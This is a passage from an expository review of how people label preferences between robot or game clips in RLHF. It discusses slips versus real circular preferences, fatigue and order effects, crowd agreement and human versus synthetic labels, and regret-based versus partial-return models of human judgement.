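At an error rate of 12%, about one triple in ten looks circular even when the person has a consistent ranking. Random answers would make one in four circular. Each participant in the robot-arm experiment judged 105 of the 435 possible pairs among 30 trajectories. If those pairs were chosen at random, they would include all three pairs from about 57 triples, and errors alone would make about six of those triples circular. Lyu and colleagues did not report how many were circular.

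Researchers who study lotteries ask every question more than once to separate slips from real circles. A real circle should come back, while slips should fall in different places. In *Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023), for example, 220 people judged each choice four times. *Risky decision making* used a similar analysis on choices designed to provoke circles and found that very few participants, if any, had truly circular preferences.

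Lotteries are a few printed numbers, so this may not carry over to videos, where evaluators might attend to speed in one pair and collisions in the next. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whose method sorts trajectories into a ranked list and therefore needs transitivity, accepts that violations can occur even without noise. But its human test used labels from one of its own researchers and did not look for circles. Until someone repeats whole triples of trajectories, slips are the simpler explanation for most of the circles in one person's answers. (Pooling several people's answers can also create circles when every individual is consistent.)

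### Drift, fatigue and order

Preferences can also change gradually. *Testing Transitivity* had people make the same lottery choices over many sessions, and for 21 of 22 participants, reversals were more common between sessions that were further apart. Independent errors would not produce that pattern, because they would be equally likely however far apart the sessions were. The man who changed his mind about collisions showed a similar shift within fifteen minutes. His early and late answers reflect different criteria, but a reward model trained on them would fit them as a single fixed preference.

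Boredom and tiredness may have a similar effect. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* offers some evidence from text labelling.

The 2026 study followed three annotators through successive batches and counted how often each gave the same label several times in a row. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9, mostly because of two of the annotators. Agreement between annotators fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became common. The same check would work better on pairs of clips, because if the program randomly chooses which clip goes on which side, the behaviour in the clips can't explain a long run of "left".

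The robot-arm evaluators got faster during the session. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the evaluators' growing familiarity with the task and their own criteria, but the evaluators could also have sped up because they were looking less closely.

Most evidence on order effects comes from people who met robots in person and rated them. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), participants rated the first of two robots 3.86 on average and the second 3.35. *Dancing with REEM-C* (2024), in which a humanoid robot led people in a dance, found that the order of the trials affected people's confidence more than the robot's signals did, though it affected their comfort less. But *When Should Robots Intervene* (2026) found that order had almost no effect when people chose directly between two robot systems. Of its 32 participants, 13 preferred the system they met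 first, 16 preferred the second and 3 had no preference.

None of these experiments tested whether the order or position of the two clips in a pair affects people's answers. An evaluator who clicks "left" whenever two clips look alike will seem consistent if the pair is repeated in the same arrangement. Swapping the clips in the repeated pair would reveal this habit.

### Answers constructed on the spot

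The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that the evaluator has a preference and sometimes misreports it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, dispute that assumption for language models. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on ("non-attitudes") or formed an opinion from whatever the question brought to mind ("constructed preferences").

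Ghafouri and colleagues used two collections of ratings on 100-point scales. One annotator rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, and it is hard to see what opinion those numbers could express. Another rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had rated identical material at least 15 points apart, and classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These percentages cover only answers already known to be inconsistent. Some of the large swings may also come from people using the rating scale inconsistently, a problem that comparisons avoid, rather than from lacking a preference.

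One reply is that unstable answers can still have a stable average. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent as a reward difference of about 1.1. This person would give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time, but with enough of their answers we could estimate which option they prefer and how strongly.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but they argue that the average is meaningless if there was no preference and misleading if the answers vary with something irrelevant, such as wording or the order of presentation. They also found that, in the collection where people rated how harmful requests were, the less consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on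 18.6% of requests. The consistent annotators weren't necessarily right, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's choices between chatbot answers containing advertisements, repeatedly split the data into random halves and compared the preferences estimated from each half. The reliability was about 0.97. But these estimates average over many people, so they could be stable even if individuals often changed their answers. Any bias the annotators shared would also appear in both halves.

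Evaluators of robot videos seem to form at least some of their preferences while comparing clips. Few people have a view on the best angle for gripping a can until someone asks them to compare two grips, and in the interviews, people were working out their criteria as they watched. Their answers may settle once they have seen enough attempts, which would support starting with varied pairs and discarding or repeating the earliest labels. Ten repeats in one sitting are too few to show whether one evaluator's average is stable, so researchers would have to show the same pairs many times over several days, swapping the clips on some showings.

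## How often do people contradict each other and the hidden reward?

A person who gives the same answer twice may still disagree with everyone else or with the hidden reward. Metcalf and colleagues could check for both, because fifty people judged each pair of clips of their simulated walker and every clip had a hidden reward.

The walker had three tasks (stand, walk and run), and for each task people labelled ten rounds of 200 pairs of clips. In total, 2,033 people from 46 countries took part. They gave 138 answers each on average, and the busiest gave 1,897. Nobody judged the same pair twice, so the study measures how often people agree with each other but not whether a person would give the same answer twice.

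The walker first moved about for 10,000 steps without any labels. It had not yet been trained for any task, so the crowd judged the same 200 pairs of flailing movements for standing, walking and running. After that, each task had its own walker, which trained for 20,000 steps between rounds of labelling. The tenth round came at 190,000 steps, and the walkers then trained for another 310,000 steps with no new labels.

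### How far the fifty people agreed

With fifty people, Fleiss' kappa is based on how many of the 1,225 possible pairs of people agree. If 34 people choose the left clip and 16 choose the right, 681 pairs agree, or 56%. That is little more than the 50% expected by chance when left and right are equally common overall, so kappa is about 0.1. Kappa is 0.45 for a 42–8 split, 1 when everyone agrees, and roughly 0 for an even split.

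The actual results were close to these examples, with kappa across the three tasks at about 0.1 in the first round and 0.45 in the last. The later figure could come from every pair splitting 42–8 or from a mixture of unanimous and evenly divided pairs. By the eighth round of walking and running, pairs with high agreement were about as common as pairs with low agreement. For standing, most pairs had high agreement.

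The low starting point is unsurprising because it is hard to tell which of two flailing robots runs better. Metcalf and colleagues also scored each pair from 0 (an even split) to 1 (everyone agrees) and called anything below 0.4 a weak preference. Most first-round pairs were weak by this measure. If everyone picks left or right, a 40–10 split scores about 0.4, so a preference can count as weak even when a large majority agrees.

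### The crowd and the hidden reward

In the first round, the crowd's majority label matched the synthetic label on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. The crowd called some pairs equal and the synthetic labeller never did, so every crowd tie counted as a mismatch. If, for example, the crowd called 20% of the running pairs equal, it would have contradicted the reward on 22% of all running pairs and matched it on 73% of those where it picked a side.

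Those ties count as errors under the hidden reward, because the synthetic labeller prefers a clip with a total reward of 3.01 to one with 3.00. But it is sensible for a person to call two ways of falling over equally good examples of running, and the walkers trained on such answers did well at first.

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round label match | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| Score after one round, human labels | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
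| Score after one round, synthetic labels | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Score during the ten rounds, human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Score during the ten rounds, synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Score after the last round, human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Score after the last round, synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Each score, which the paper calls a normalised return, is the hidden reward a walker earned divided by the amount earned by a walker trained directly on that reward. A score of 1 means the labels worked as well as the reward.

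After a single round, human labels produced better walkers than synthetic labels on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the ties. When two clips are almost equally bad, the synthetic labeller still picks a winner, which trains the reward model to score them as if one were clearly better. A human tie trains it to score them similarly. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it with a synthetic labeller that declares near-ties, since theirs declared only exact ones. The 1.01 for running is also less impressive than it looks, because running takes a long time to learn and a walker trained on the hidden reward had presumably barely started either.

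The early lead soon disappeared, and the two kinds of label performed equally well over the ten rounds. A gap appeared only after the last round, and it was largest for standing, where the walkers trained on human labels scored 0.61 and the others scored 0.96.

### Why did guidance weaken as agreement rose?

People agreed with each other most in the last rounds, just before the walkers trained on their labels fell behind. Metcalf and colleagues interpret this inconsistently. They list as a finding that judging becomes challenging for people as the walker gets closer to the target behaviour, but in discussing agreement they suggest that it becomes easier, possibly because more pairs contain one clearly better example.

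Each interpretation could be right about different pairs. It is easy to judge a competent walk against a stumble but hard to choose between two competent walks. Both kinds of pair should become more common as the walker improves, and the answers for walking and running fit this. Ties became rarer at first and then more common again from about 110,000 steps, while clear preferences also increased. A single kappa for the whole round averages over the easy and hard pairs.

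Standing needs another explanation, because agreement rose steadily and ties kept falling, yet over the course of training it had the lowest label match of the three tasks. People may have shared an idea of good standing that differed from the reward, like Ana and Ben, the evaluators who both preferred the gentler robot arm. If viewers liked a walker that stays still, and the reward depended only on its height and posture, they would agree with each other and contradict the reward. Researchers could check this with interviews like those of Lyu and colleagues.

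The timing of the labels also matters, because during the last 310,000 steps both kinds of reward model scored behaviour that no evaluator had judged. The last human labels may have been good, but the reward model trained on them may have extrapolated less well. Synthetic labels also give the exact order of pairs that are too close for people to tell apart, which helps improve a walk that is already decent. From the second round on, the two kinds of labeller were also judging different clips, because each walker produced its own.

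The comparison also favours the synthetic labels because the formula that produced them also graded the final walkers. That formula can be a poor standard. The "walk" learned from human labels was really a run, with both feet leaving the ground, while the "run" may have kept one foot down. The walkers trained for walking on human labels still scored 0.80. Metcalf and colleagues had taken their walking instructions from Christiano and colleagues, who put movement to the right first and height second and didn't mention feet. People who followed those instructions made no mistake by preferring a run. The reward also didn't account for whether one foot stayed on the ground, which distinguishes a walk from a run.

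### Does it help to keep only the pairs people agree on?

If disagreement is a sign of bad labels, discarding the disputed pairs should help. Metcalf and colleagues tested this on the first-round labels. They removed the pairs that most people couldn't judge, which left 173. They then trained walkers on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, on 100 random pairs and on the 100 with the lowest agreement.

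| Pairs used | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The most disputed pairs gave the worst results on every task, so agreement carries some information about quality. But the least disputed pairs did much worse than a random selection for walking and somewhat worse for standing. They did slightly better for running, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs.

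A likely reason is that people agree most on pairs with an obvious answer. A reward model trained only on those pairs learns that getting up is better than falling over, but is trained on few examples of finer differences or of ties. The test was also fairly weak. Only about 30 of the first-round pairs had even moderate agreement, so people had agreed only slightly on most pairs in the "highest agreement" set. The highest and lowest sets also had 27 pairs in common. Selecting pairs the same way in the last round, when agreement was much higher, might have given a different result.

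### When human labels work better than exact ones

Christiano and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2017. In their robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as useful as synthetic labels to equally useful, depending on the task. In most of the Atari games, 5,500 human labels did as well as 5,500 synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones.

Random mistakes could explain a loss of that size. A left-or-right answer that is wrong 8% of the time carries at most about 60% as much information as one that is always right, and at an 11% error rate it carries at most about half. Researchers have reported error rates of 5 to 10% for human labels in Atari games. Christiano and colleagues suggest two other causes. They say the contractors who labelled the same run may have been inconsistent with each other, and that the contractors' uneven pace concentrated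 the labels on a narrow range of situations. Some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance, because each human result came from a single run, while the synthetic results averaged three or five.

Human labels gave clearly better results on two tasks, one of which was the Ant, a four-legged robot that has to move to the right. The contractors had instructions to put standing upright first and speed second. The hidden reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful for learning. An evaluator who follows the instructions will prefer an upright ant that stays in place to a toppled one that slides to the right, even if the toppled one has the higher total reward.

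The other was Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to overtake cars. An agent acting at random rarely overtakes anything, so it seldom gets a reward to learn from. If neither clip contains a reward, the synthetic labeller records a tie. The human evaluators tended to favour any progress towards overtaking. Researchers call this kind of credit for partial progress reward shaping. The agent trained on the human labels beat the one trained with the same algorithm on the real score.

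In both cases Christiano and colleagues graded the agents by the hidden reward, so an agent trained on labels that contradict that reward can still learn to earn more of it. A low match between labels and reward is some evidence of human error, but it can also mean that people noticed progress that the reward formula doesn't count until later.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) made the comparison on a larger scale in *Uni-RLHF*. They hired about 100 people with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning to label clips from 30 tasks. The agents then learned from fixed collections of recordings instead of practising. In all five Atari games in the study, agents scored higher on average with human labels than with synthetic ones, although in Pong, Boxing and Enduro the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. In Breakout, the agent scored 33.5 with human labels and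 3.0 with synthetic ones. In Qbert, it scored about 11,300 with human labels, slightly above the 11,000 from training on the real score. The contractors in 2017 had apparently been unable to judge short clips of Qbert, but the new agent had recorded games to copy, so its success doesn't show that the clips had become easier to judge.

The driving tasks are more informative because Yuan and colleagues graded the agents by how often they succeeded rather than by reward. In a left turn across traffic, agents trained on a reward carefully built from eight factors succeeded 53% of the time, agents trained on synthetic labels 52%, and agents trained on human labels 70%. The reward was evidently flawed for left turns, and where people's labels contradicted it, the people were probably right more often than not. In cruising, agents trained on human labels succeeded 62% of the time, compared with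 55% for synthetic labels and 71% for the reward. All three methods did about equally well when another car cut in.

Whether human or synthetic labels give better results can also depend on the learning method. On nine sets of recordings of simulated walking robots, one of Yuan and colleagues' training algorithms averaged 73 points with human labels and 74 with synthetic ones. Another averaged 52 with human labels and 75 with synthetic ones, but with a different type of reward model it averaged 72 with human labels and 63 with synthetic ones. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one combination of reward model and algorithm did much worse with synthetic labels than with human ones, while two other methods gave similar results with both. The paper concludes that researchers shouldn't treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable.

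### Agreement in other human-labelled collections

For the left turn, Yuan and colleagues also compared their workers' labels with their own, which they treated as expert labels. They labelled 300 clips and had five workers label 100 each under three conditions. In the first, workers saw only a description of the task. In the second, they also saw five worked examples with explanations. The third added a filter that threw out labels from anyone who did too badly on a set of expert-labelled pairs. Each addition improved accuracy significantly, and agreement with the experts reached 98% in the third condition.

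This is the highest figure in this section, and the filter raises it by removing people who disagree with the experts. It measures whether workers share the researchers' view of a good left turn, without reference to the hidden reward. The agents' success rate suggests that the researchers' view was a good one.

The figure also comes from one task out of thirty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested five ways of fitting reward models to crowd labels from the same project. None predicted the workers' other answers well, and carefully chosen pairs worked no better than random ones. The best of these methods had worked well on synthetic labels of which roughly 5 to 15% were wrong. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers wanted different things, so no single reward could fit them all. Workers who were merely erratic would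 also be hard to predict, and distinguishing between these explanations would require several answers to the same pair, as in the walker study.

How much people disagree depends partly on whether they may decline to answer. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked five people which of two videos showed robot hands moving in a more human-like way, and told them to choose only when they saw a significant difference. In the tests of the trained hands, people answered "not sure" in 51 to 62% of trials. Across tasks, the share ranged from 26% for handling a pen to 71% for one of the catching tasks. If Ding and colleagues had discouraged that answer, as Christiano and colleagues did for the Atari games, agreement on the same videos would probably have looked worse.

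Ding and colleagues found that most of the five people's preferences agreed with the group's. Each person saw different random pairs of videos, though, so some of the disagreements may reflect the videos rather than the viewers. There is no hidden reward for moving like a human, so we can't check whose preferences were right.

*Preference Transformer* reports that its human labellers disagreed with the synthetic labeller quite often on every task, even though they were the researchers themselves and knew the robots and tasks very well. The paper attributes the disagreement to the synthetic labeller. In its example, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze. The human evaluator noticed which way the robot was heading and chose the correct clip, while the synthetic labeller ignored direction and chose the other one.

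The training results support the researchers, although one good example can't show who was right in the other cases. The paper's own reward model can give some moments in a clip more weight than others. On the walking tasks, it did about as well with human labels as with the real reward (84 points for each). In the mazes, it scored 49 with human labels and 59 with the real reward. A standard reward model, which adds up the steps without weighting them, scored 62 on the walking tasks and 20 in the mazes with the same human labels. The labels therefore contained most of what an agent needed to earn the hidden reward, even though they often contradicted it. If the researchers had tried only the standard model, its poor results would have looked like human error.

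### When most labels contradict the reward

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger mismatch in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*. They examined human labels for an Adroit task in which a simulated robot hand has to turn a pen. For recordings of a human operator, 60% of the labels contradicted the hidden reward. For a second set, which includes recordings of a policy that imitates the operator, 55% did.

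Yang and colleagues call these labels exceptionally noisy and regard them as the main limit on their method's performance on the pen tasks. To test this, they randomly flipped some of the synthetic labels for a simulated four-legged robot. Performance fell only gradually up to a flip rate of 20%. Near 50%, it dropped for every method they tested, and their own method lost much of its lead.

But random flipping can't reproduce what they found in the human labels. Someone who ignores the clips and guesses will contradict the reward half the time. Someone who tries to follow the reward and sometimes slips will contradict it less than half the time. Let $g$ be the share of answers that are guesses, and let $q$ be the chance that any other answer contradicts the reward. The total share of contradictions is

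$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}g + (1-g)\,q$$

If nobody guesses, a total of 60% means $q$ is also 60%. If half the answers are guesses, $q$ has to be 70%. The more people guessed, the more consistently the remaining answers must have gone against the reward.

Chance could produce such figures in a small collection. Among 100 random labels, 55 or more would contradict the reward about 18% of the time, and 60 or more about 3% of the time. In a collection of several hundred labels, chance would be very unlikely to produce a 60% contradiction rate.

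The way ties were counted might explain these rates. If a human tie counts as a contradiction whenever the reward totals differ, as it did in the walker study, then 40% ties and 20% reversed choices would add up to 60%, even though most of the evaluators' choices would agree with the reward. Someone may also have stored "left" as "right" in the data, in which case the true rates would be 40% and 45%, which are still high but no longer strange. Anyone with the data could check both explanations in a few minutes.

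The evaluators may also have judged something other than the reward total. A clip that begins with the pen almost in place can collect a lot of reward while the hand does very little, and a viewer may prefer a clip in which the hand starts badly and recovers. Knox and colleagues' idea of regret would predict some choices like this. The reward might also depend on things viewers can't see, like the torques that Christiano and colleagues removed from their robot tasks. Yang and colleagues credit the labels to *Preference Transformer*. If its researchers also labelled the pen clips, the evaluators were experts and are less likely to have misunderstood the task.

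The trained agents' scores don't settle how often people's labels contradict the reward. Yang and colleagues' method scored 70 and 89 on the two pen tasks, and the method from *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* scored 76 and 75. Agents that Yuan and colleagues trained on the real reward scored 78 and 83, apparently on the same scale. These similar scores are only weak evidence that the labels aren't mostly backwards, because agents that learn from fixed recordings can do well by staying close to what they have seen, even if their reward is wrong. Yang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on other tasks for this reason, and for the pen they added a term that pulls the policy towards the recorded actions. Yuan and colleagues also trained agents for the first pen task on synthetic labels, which by definition never contradict the reward, and those agents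 scored only 50 to 64. Scores on these tasks evidently depend more on the recordings and the algorithm than on the labels.

A better test would be to have several new people label the same pen clips without seeing the old answers. If they mostly disagree with each other, the original labels contain little information about anyone's preferences. If they agree with each other but still contradict the reward, they share a standard that the reward doesn't measure, so their answers aren't noise.

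## What are people judging, if not the sum of rewards?

An evaluator can have exactly the goals that the hidden reward measures and still disagree with the synthetic labeller, which counts only the rewards inside each clip. A person watching a delivery van may also notice that it is driving away from the customer, which adds no penalty during the clip but will lead to a large one afterwards. Researchers who assume that people add up rewards will count that person's answer as a mistake.

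Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to ignore anything outside the clip. They assumed that people judge by the sum of rewards, and nearly all later work has kept that assumption.

### Partial return and regret

The sum of the rewards within a segment is its *partial return*. The main alternative also uses the *value* of a state, which is the total reward the agent can collect from there if it makes the best possible decisions. A van one street from its customer is in a higher-value state than a van across town, even if neither has earned any reward yet.

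Write $V^*(s)$ for the value of state $s$, and let a segment σ run from state $s_0$ to state $s_L$. When chance plays no part, Knox and colleagues define its *regret* as

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} r_t + V^*(s_L)\Big)$$

The first term is the best total the agent could have earned from the start of the segment onward. The sum in brackets is the reward it actually collected plus the best total it can still earn afterward. Regret is therefore the reward lost through the decisions in the segment, and it is zero if every decision was as good as possible.

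Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the goal is five steps away, and the task ends when the agent reaches it. In one segment, the agent moves two steps closer to the goal, and in another, it moves two steps farther away.

| | Two steps closer | Two steps farther |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | −5 | −5 |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value at the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

Under the partial-return formula the two segments are equal, so the probability of choosing the first is 0.5. The regret formula has the same shape but uses the difference in regret:

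$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4}} \approx 0.98$$

If two agents earn the same total reward but one is getting closer to its goal, a synthetic labeller would record a tie. Most people would presumably choose the agent that is getting closer, and a study that counts ties strictly would mark all of those choices wrong. The Enduro evaluators who gave credit for progress towards overtaking made the choices that regret would predict.

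The two formulas give the same probabilities when chance plays no part and both segments start in the same state and run until the task ends, because no reward is left to collect afterwards. The disagreement comes from cutting recordings into clips, which is partly why Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used whole trajectories in their work on repairing reward functions.

Chance complicates matters, because a good decision can turn out badly. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $1 and pays $100 one time in a thousand, so buying it loses 90 cents on average. A clip in which the buyer wins has a partial return of 99, far above the 0 for a clip in which nobody buys anything. For worlds with chance, Knox and colleagues charge each decision with its average shortfall,

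$$V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$$

where $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the total the agent can expect if it takes action $a_t$ and then makes the best decisions. The winner's regret is 0.90, the same as a loser's, and the regret of not buying is 0.

### What people chose in the delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested both formulas on the delivery game, in which a vehicle moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Players had learned the scoring rule in dollars but saw no totals while judging, and each segment lasted three moves. Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people, then dropped 58 for low scores on a comprehension test and another 35 who had at least once preferred a segment in which the vehicle hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

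The sheep rule is stricter than it sounds. Someone with a 5% chance of error on each of ten such pairs would have a 40% chance of breaking it, and 41% of the people who passed the comprehension test did break it. The remaining answers probably contain fewer mistakes than those of an ordinary workforce. The rule doesn't obviously favour either formula, since hitting a sheep is terrible under both.

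Knox and colleagues found that people tended to choose the segment that improved the vehicle's position more, even when the gap in partial return was fixed. This held both for pairs with a gap of exactly one dollar and, separately, for pairs with a gap of two dollars. The correlations were about 0.3, which is moderate but far too strong to be likely by chance. If people only added up rewards, the vehicle's starting and finishing positions would make no difference within either group.

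The researchers then used cross-entropy loss (lower is better) to measure how well each formula predicted answers they had held back from the fitting. The last column below converts each loss into the accuracy of a forecaster with the same loss, who is equally confident in every answer and whose confidence matches that accuracy.

| Formula | Loss | Equivalent forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
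| Partial return | 0.620 | 69% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 74% |
| Start value, partial return and end value, with fitted weights | 0.548 | 76% |

None of these formulas could reach a loss of zero, because every answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.693 under all of them. The gap between partial return and regret would probably be smaller on pairs of clips drawn at random, because Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the two formulas disagreed.

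The fitted weights in the last row, scaled so that partial return has a weight of 1, are 0.94 for the value of the final state and −0.53 for the value of the starting state. Pure regret would give all three weights the same size, and pure partial return would give the two state values no weight. People therefore accounted almost fully for where the vehicle ended up, but made only about half the adjustment that regret requires for where it started, so they gave a vehicle some credit for starting near its destination.

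Knox and colleagues also tried adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, but this made no difference to any of the formulas. That may be because the sheep rule had already removed many of the people with visible lapses.

### Rewards that fit every answer and still mislead

The choice of formula also affects what an agent learns. A formula is *identifiable* if unlimited answers, produced exactly as it describes, would be enough to recover a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. Knox and colleagues proved that the regret formula is identifiable and that the partial-return formula, in general, is not.

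In the grid example, suppose we add 2 to every reward, so that each step gives 1 instead of −1. The partial return of both two-step segments rises from −2 to 2, so the difference between them is still zero. The added constant cancels out for any two segments of equal length, so the two reward functions predict the same answers and no number of comparisons can separate them. But an agent that loses reward with each step will walk straight to the goal, while one that gains reward with each step will stay away from the goal to keep accumulating reward.

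Regret doesn't have this problem, because computing it requires working out which decisions are best under the proposed reward. If each step earned 1, heading for the goal would be a mistake, and the formula would predict that people prefer the agent that walks away. People's real answers would quickly contradict that prediction and so rule out the proposed reward.

The flaw matters only in tasks whose length depends on what the agent does. When every attempt lasts equally long, adding a constant to the reward raises all the totals by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how they compare. Researchers often force their tasks to have a fixed length, and Knox and colleagues suspect this flaw is part of the reason.

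It certainly affected their own experiment. In the first 1,437 preferences they collected, the two segments in a pair always contained the same number of moves before any ending. Rewards fitted to these answers with the partial-return formula always produced a vehicle that did worse than one moving at random, while rewards fitted with the regret formula always produced a nearly optimal one. The researchers then collected more pairs solely to help the partial-return formula, including some in which one segment ended earlier than the other.

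With all the data, the difference was much smaller. Knox and colleagues divided the preferences into sets of various sizes and trained on each set separately. Sets of about 180 or more gave nearly optimal vehicles under both formulas, although the regret formula did slightly better almost every time. With sets of about 18 to 90, the regret formula gave nearly optimal vehicles more often. In this game, then, using the wrong formula mostly meant that more labels were needed, provided that someone had noticed which pairs were missing.

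Regret would have an advantage even if people could follow either criterion perfectly. On 100 randomly generated versions of the game, Knox and colleagues trained each formula on synthetic labels it had produced itself. The regret version reached nearly optimal behaviour more often at every dataset size, from 3 to 3,000 preferences. This shows only that regret labels would be more useful. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have since tried to steer people towards one criterion or the other.

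Most systems still fit the partial-return formula. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what they learn if people judge by regret instead. A segment's regret is a sum of shortfalls, one for each step. A program that fits a sum of rewards to people's choices will therefore learn the shortfalls with a minus sign, which researchers call the optimal advantage, and treat them as rewards. In the grid example, the true reward is −1 for every step, but the program would learn 0 for a step closer and −2 for a step farther away (one step wasted and another to undo it), up to an added constant.

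An agent that takes the highest-scoring step will still reach the goal, but the learned numbers depend on the map. If someone moved the goal, a penalty of 1 per step would still be correct, while the 0 and the −2 would be attached to the wrong steps.

### Can people recognise a good decision?

The regret formula assumes that people can tell good decisions from bad ones. A beginner who watches a chess master give up a queen may see a blunder, and the move's actual regret would then be a poor predictor of the beginner's answer. Knox and colleagues accept that the assumption is weaker when evaluators know less about the task. They designed the delivery game so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best route was hard to find from most squares. The regret formula still predicted people's choices better than the sum of rewards did, so it seems to work despite some misjudgement.

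But this result comes from one small town with clear rules that people had just practised, and three moves are easy to follow. A person who knows that a sheep costs fifty dollars can estimate where a route is leading, while someone seeing a walking robot for the first time has much less information to judge by. The game also had no chance events, so the experiment can't show whether people would favour the lottery winner or the person who kept their dollar. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, depending on how they are trained and asked.

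Regret is also hard to compute during training, because it requires finding the best possible behaviour under each candidate reward function. In the delivery game, Knox and colleagues approximated that behaviour with about 70 policies they had prepared in advance. Preparing a good set for a robot hand would be far harder.

### What the evaluator expects to happen next

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models a person as judging a segment by the rewards it contains plus the value they personally assign to its final state. That value may be wrong, because the model doesn't assume that evaluators know the best possible future. Two people with the same goals can therefore give opposite answers if one thinks the van can get through the next street and the other thinks the street is blocked.

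Assmus and colleagues' formula for segment length also includes a guess about the future, which they assume people base on the agent they are watching. An evaluator who sees a van hesitate at every junction would then expect it to keep hesitating. This requires less of people than regret does, since they only have to understand how this agent behaves and what its actions lead to. Assmus and colleagues argue that people can learn this by watching the segments, which seems more plausible after a hundred clips than after one.

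The difference matters most when a choice is good for a skilled agent and dangerous for a clumsy one. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If the evaluator chooses it because they expect perfect driving, but the trained car drives imperfectly, the car may go over the edge.

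Their formula keeps the structure of regret but replaces the best possible policy with the one the evaluator imagines. It scores a segment by adding up

$$Q^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t, a_t) - V^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t)$$

over its steps. This is how much better each action is than the imagined agent's usual behaviour, if that agent takes over afterwards.

They illustrate this with a choice between a safe action that leads to 0 and a risky one that leads to a second choice, where the agent either wins 10 or loses 10. An evaluator who expects perfect play values the risky action at 10 and will almost certainly prefer it. But if the trained agent will make the losing choice 70% of the time, the risky action is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, and an evaluator who knew this would choose the safe action with a probability of about 0.98. Conversely, an evaluator who underestimates a good agent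 will train it to avoid risks it could have handled.

Dandekar and colleagues then argue that an evaluator should hold whatever belief produces the most useful labels, meaning labels that let training reach the best policy possible from the available pairs. If comparisons are unlimited and free of errors, and the agent can represent any policy, evaluators should assume perfect behaviour. With a few hundred comparisons or a limited network, a different assumption can produce better labels. Evaluators can't follow this rule exactly, because the best belief depends on details of the learning algorithm that they don't know.

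They also prove a limit on the damage. Suppose the evaluator's estimate of one action in one state is off by δ, and future rewards are discounted by γ per step. Then the trained policy's expected total $J$ satisfies

$$J \ge J_{\text{ideal}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The agent loses at most δ each time it visits that state, and the discounted number of visits can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99 and δ at 1, the total loss could be as high as 100, which is a weak guarantee. An agent that rarely visits the state would lose far less. The proof also covers only single-step segments, noiseless labels and a policy that is consistent with every label.

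In grid-world simulations, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often the agent acted at random and how much randomness the synthetic labeller expected. With one exception, the agent did best when the labeller's expectation was close to the ideal. It often did worse when the labeller expected a perfect agent.

In their human experiment, which used driving videos, the researchers primed one group of 46 people to think of the car as safe and another 46 to think of it as unsafe. The two groups' preferences differed significantly (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. An unprimed group did not differ significantly from either. The experiment therefore supports the claim that beliefs about an agent can change people's labels, but it does not show which of the two messages caused the difference.

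Watching the agent for hours also changes people's beliefs more than a brief message does. Someone who labels clips throughout training sees the agent fail constantly at first and succeed later. They might reject a risky move in the first hour and approve of the same move in the fifth, because the agent can now finish what it starts.

### Do some moments count for more than others?

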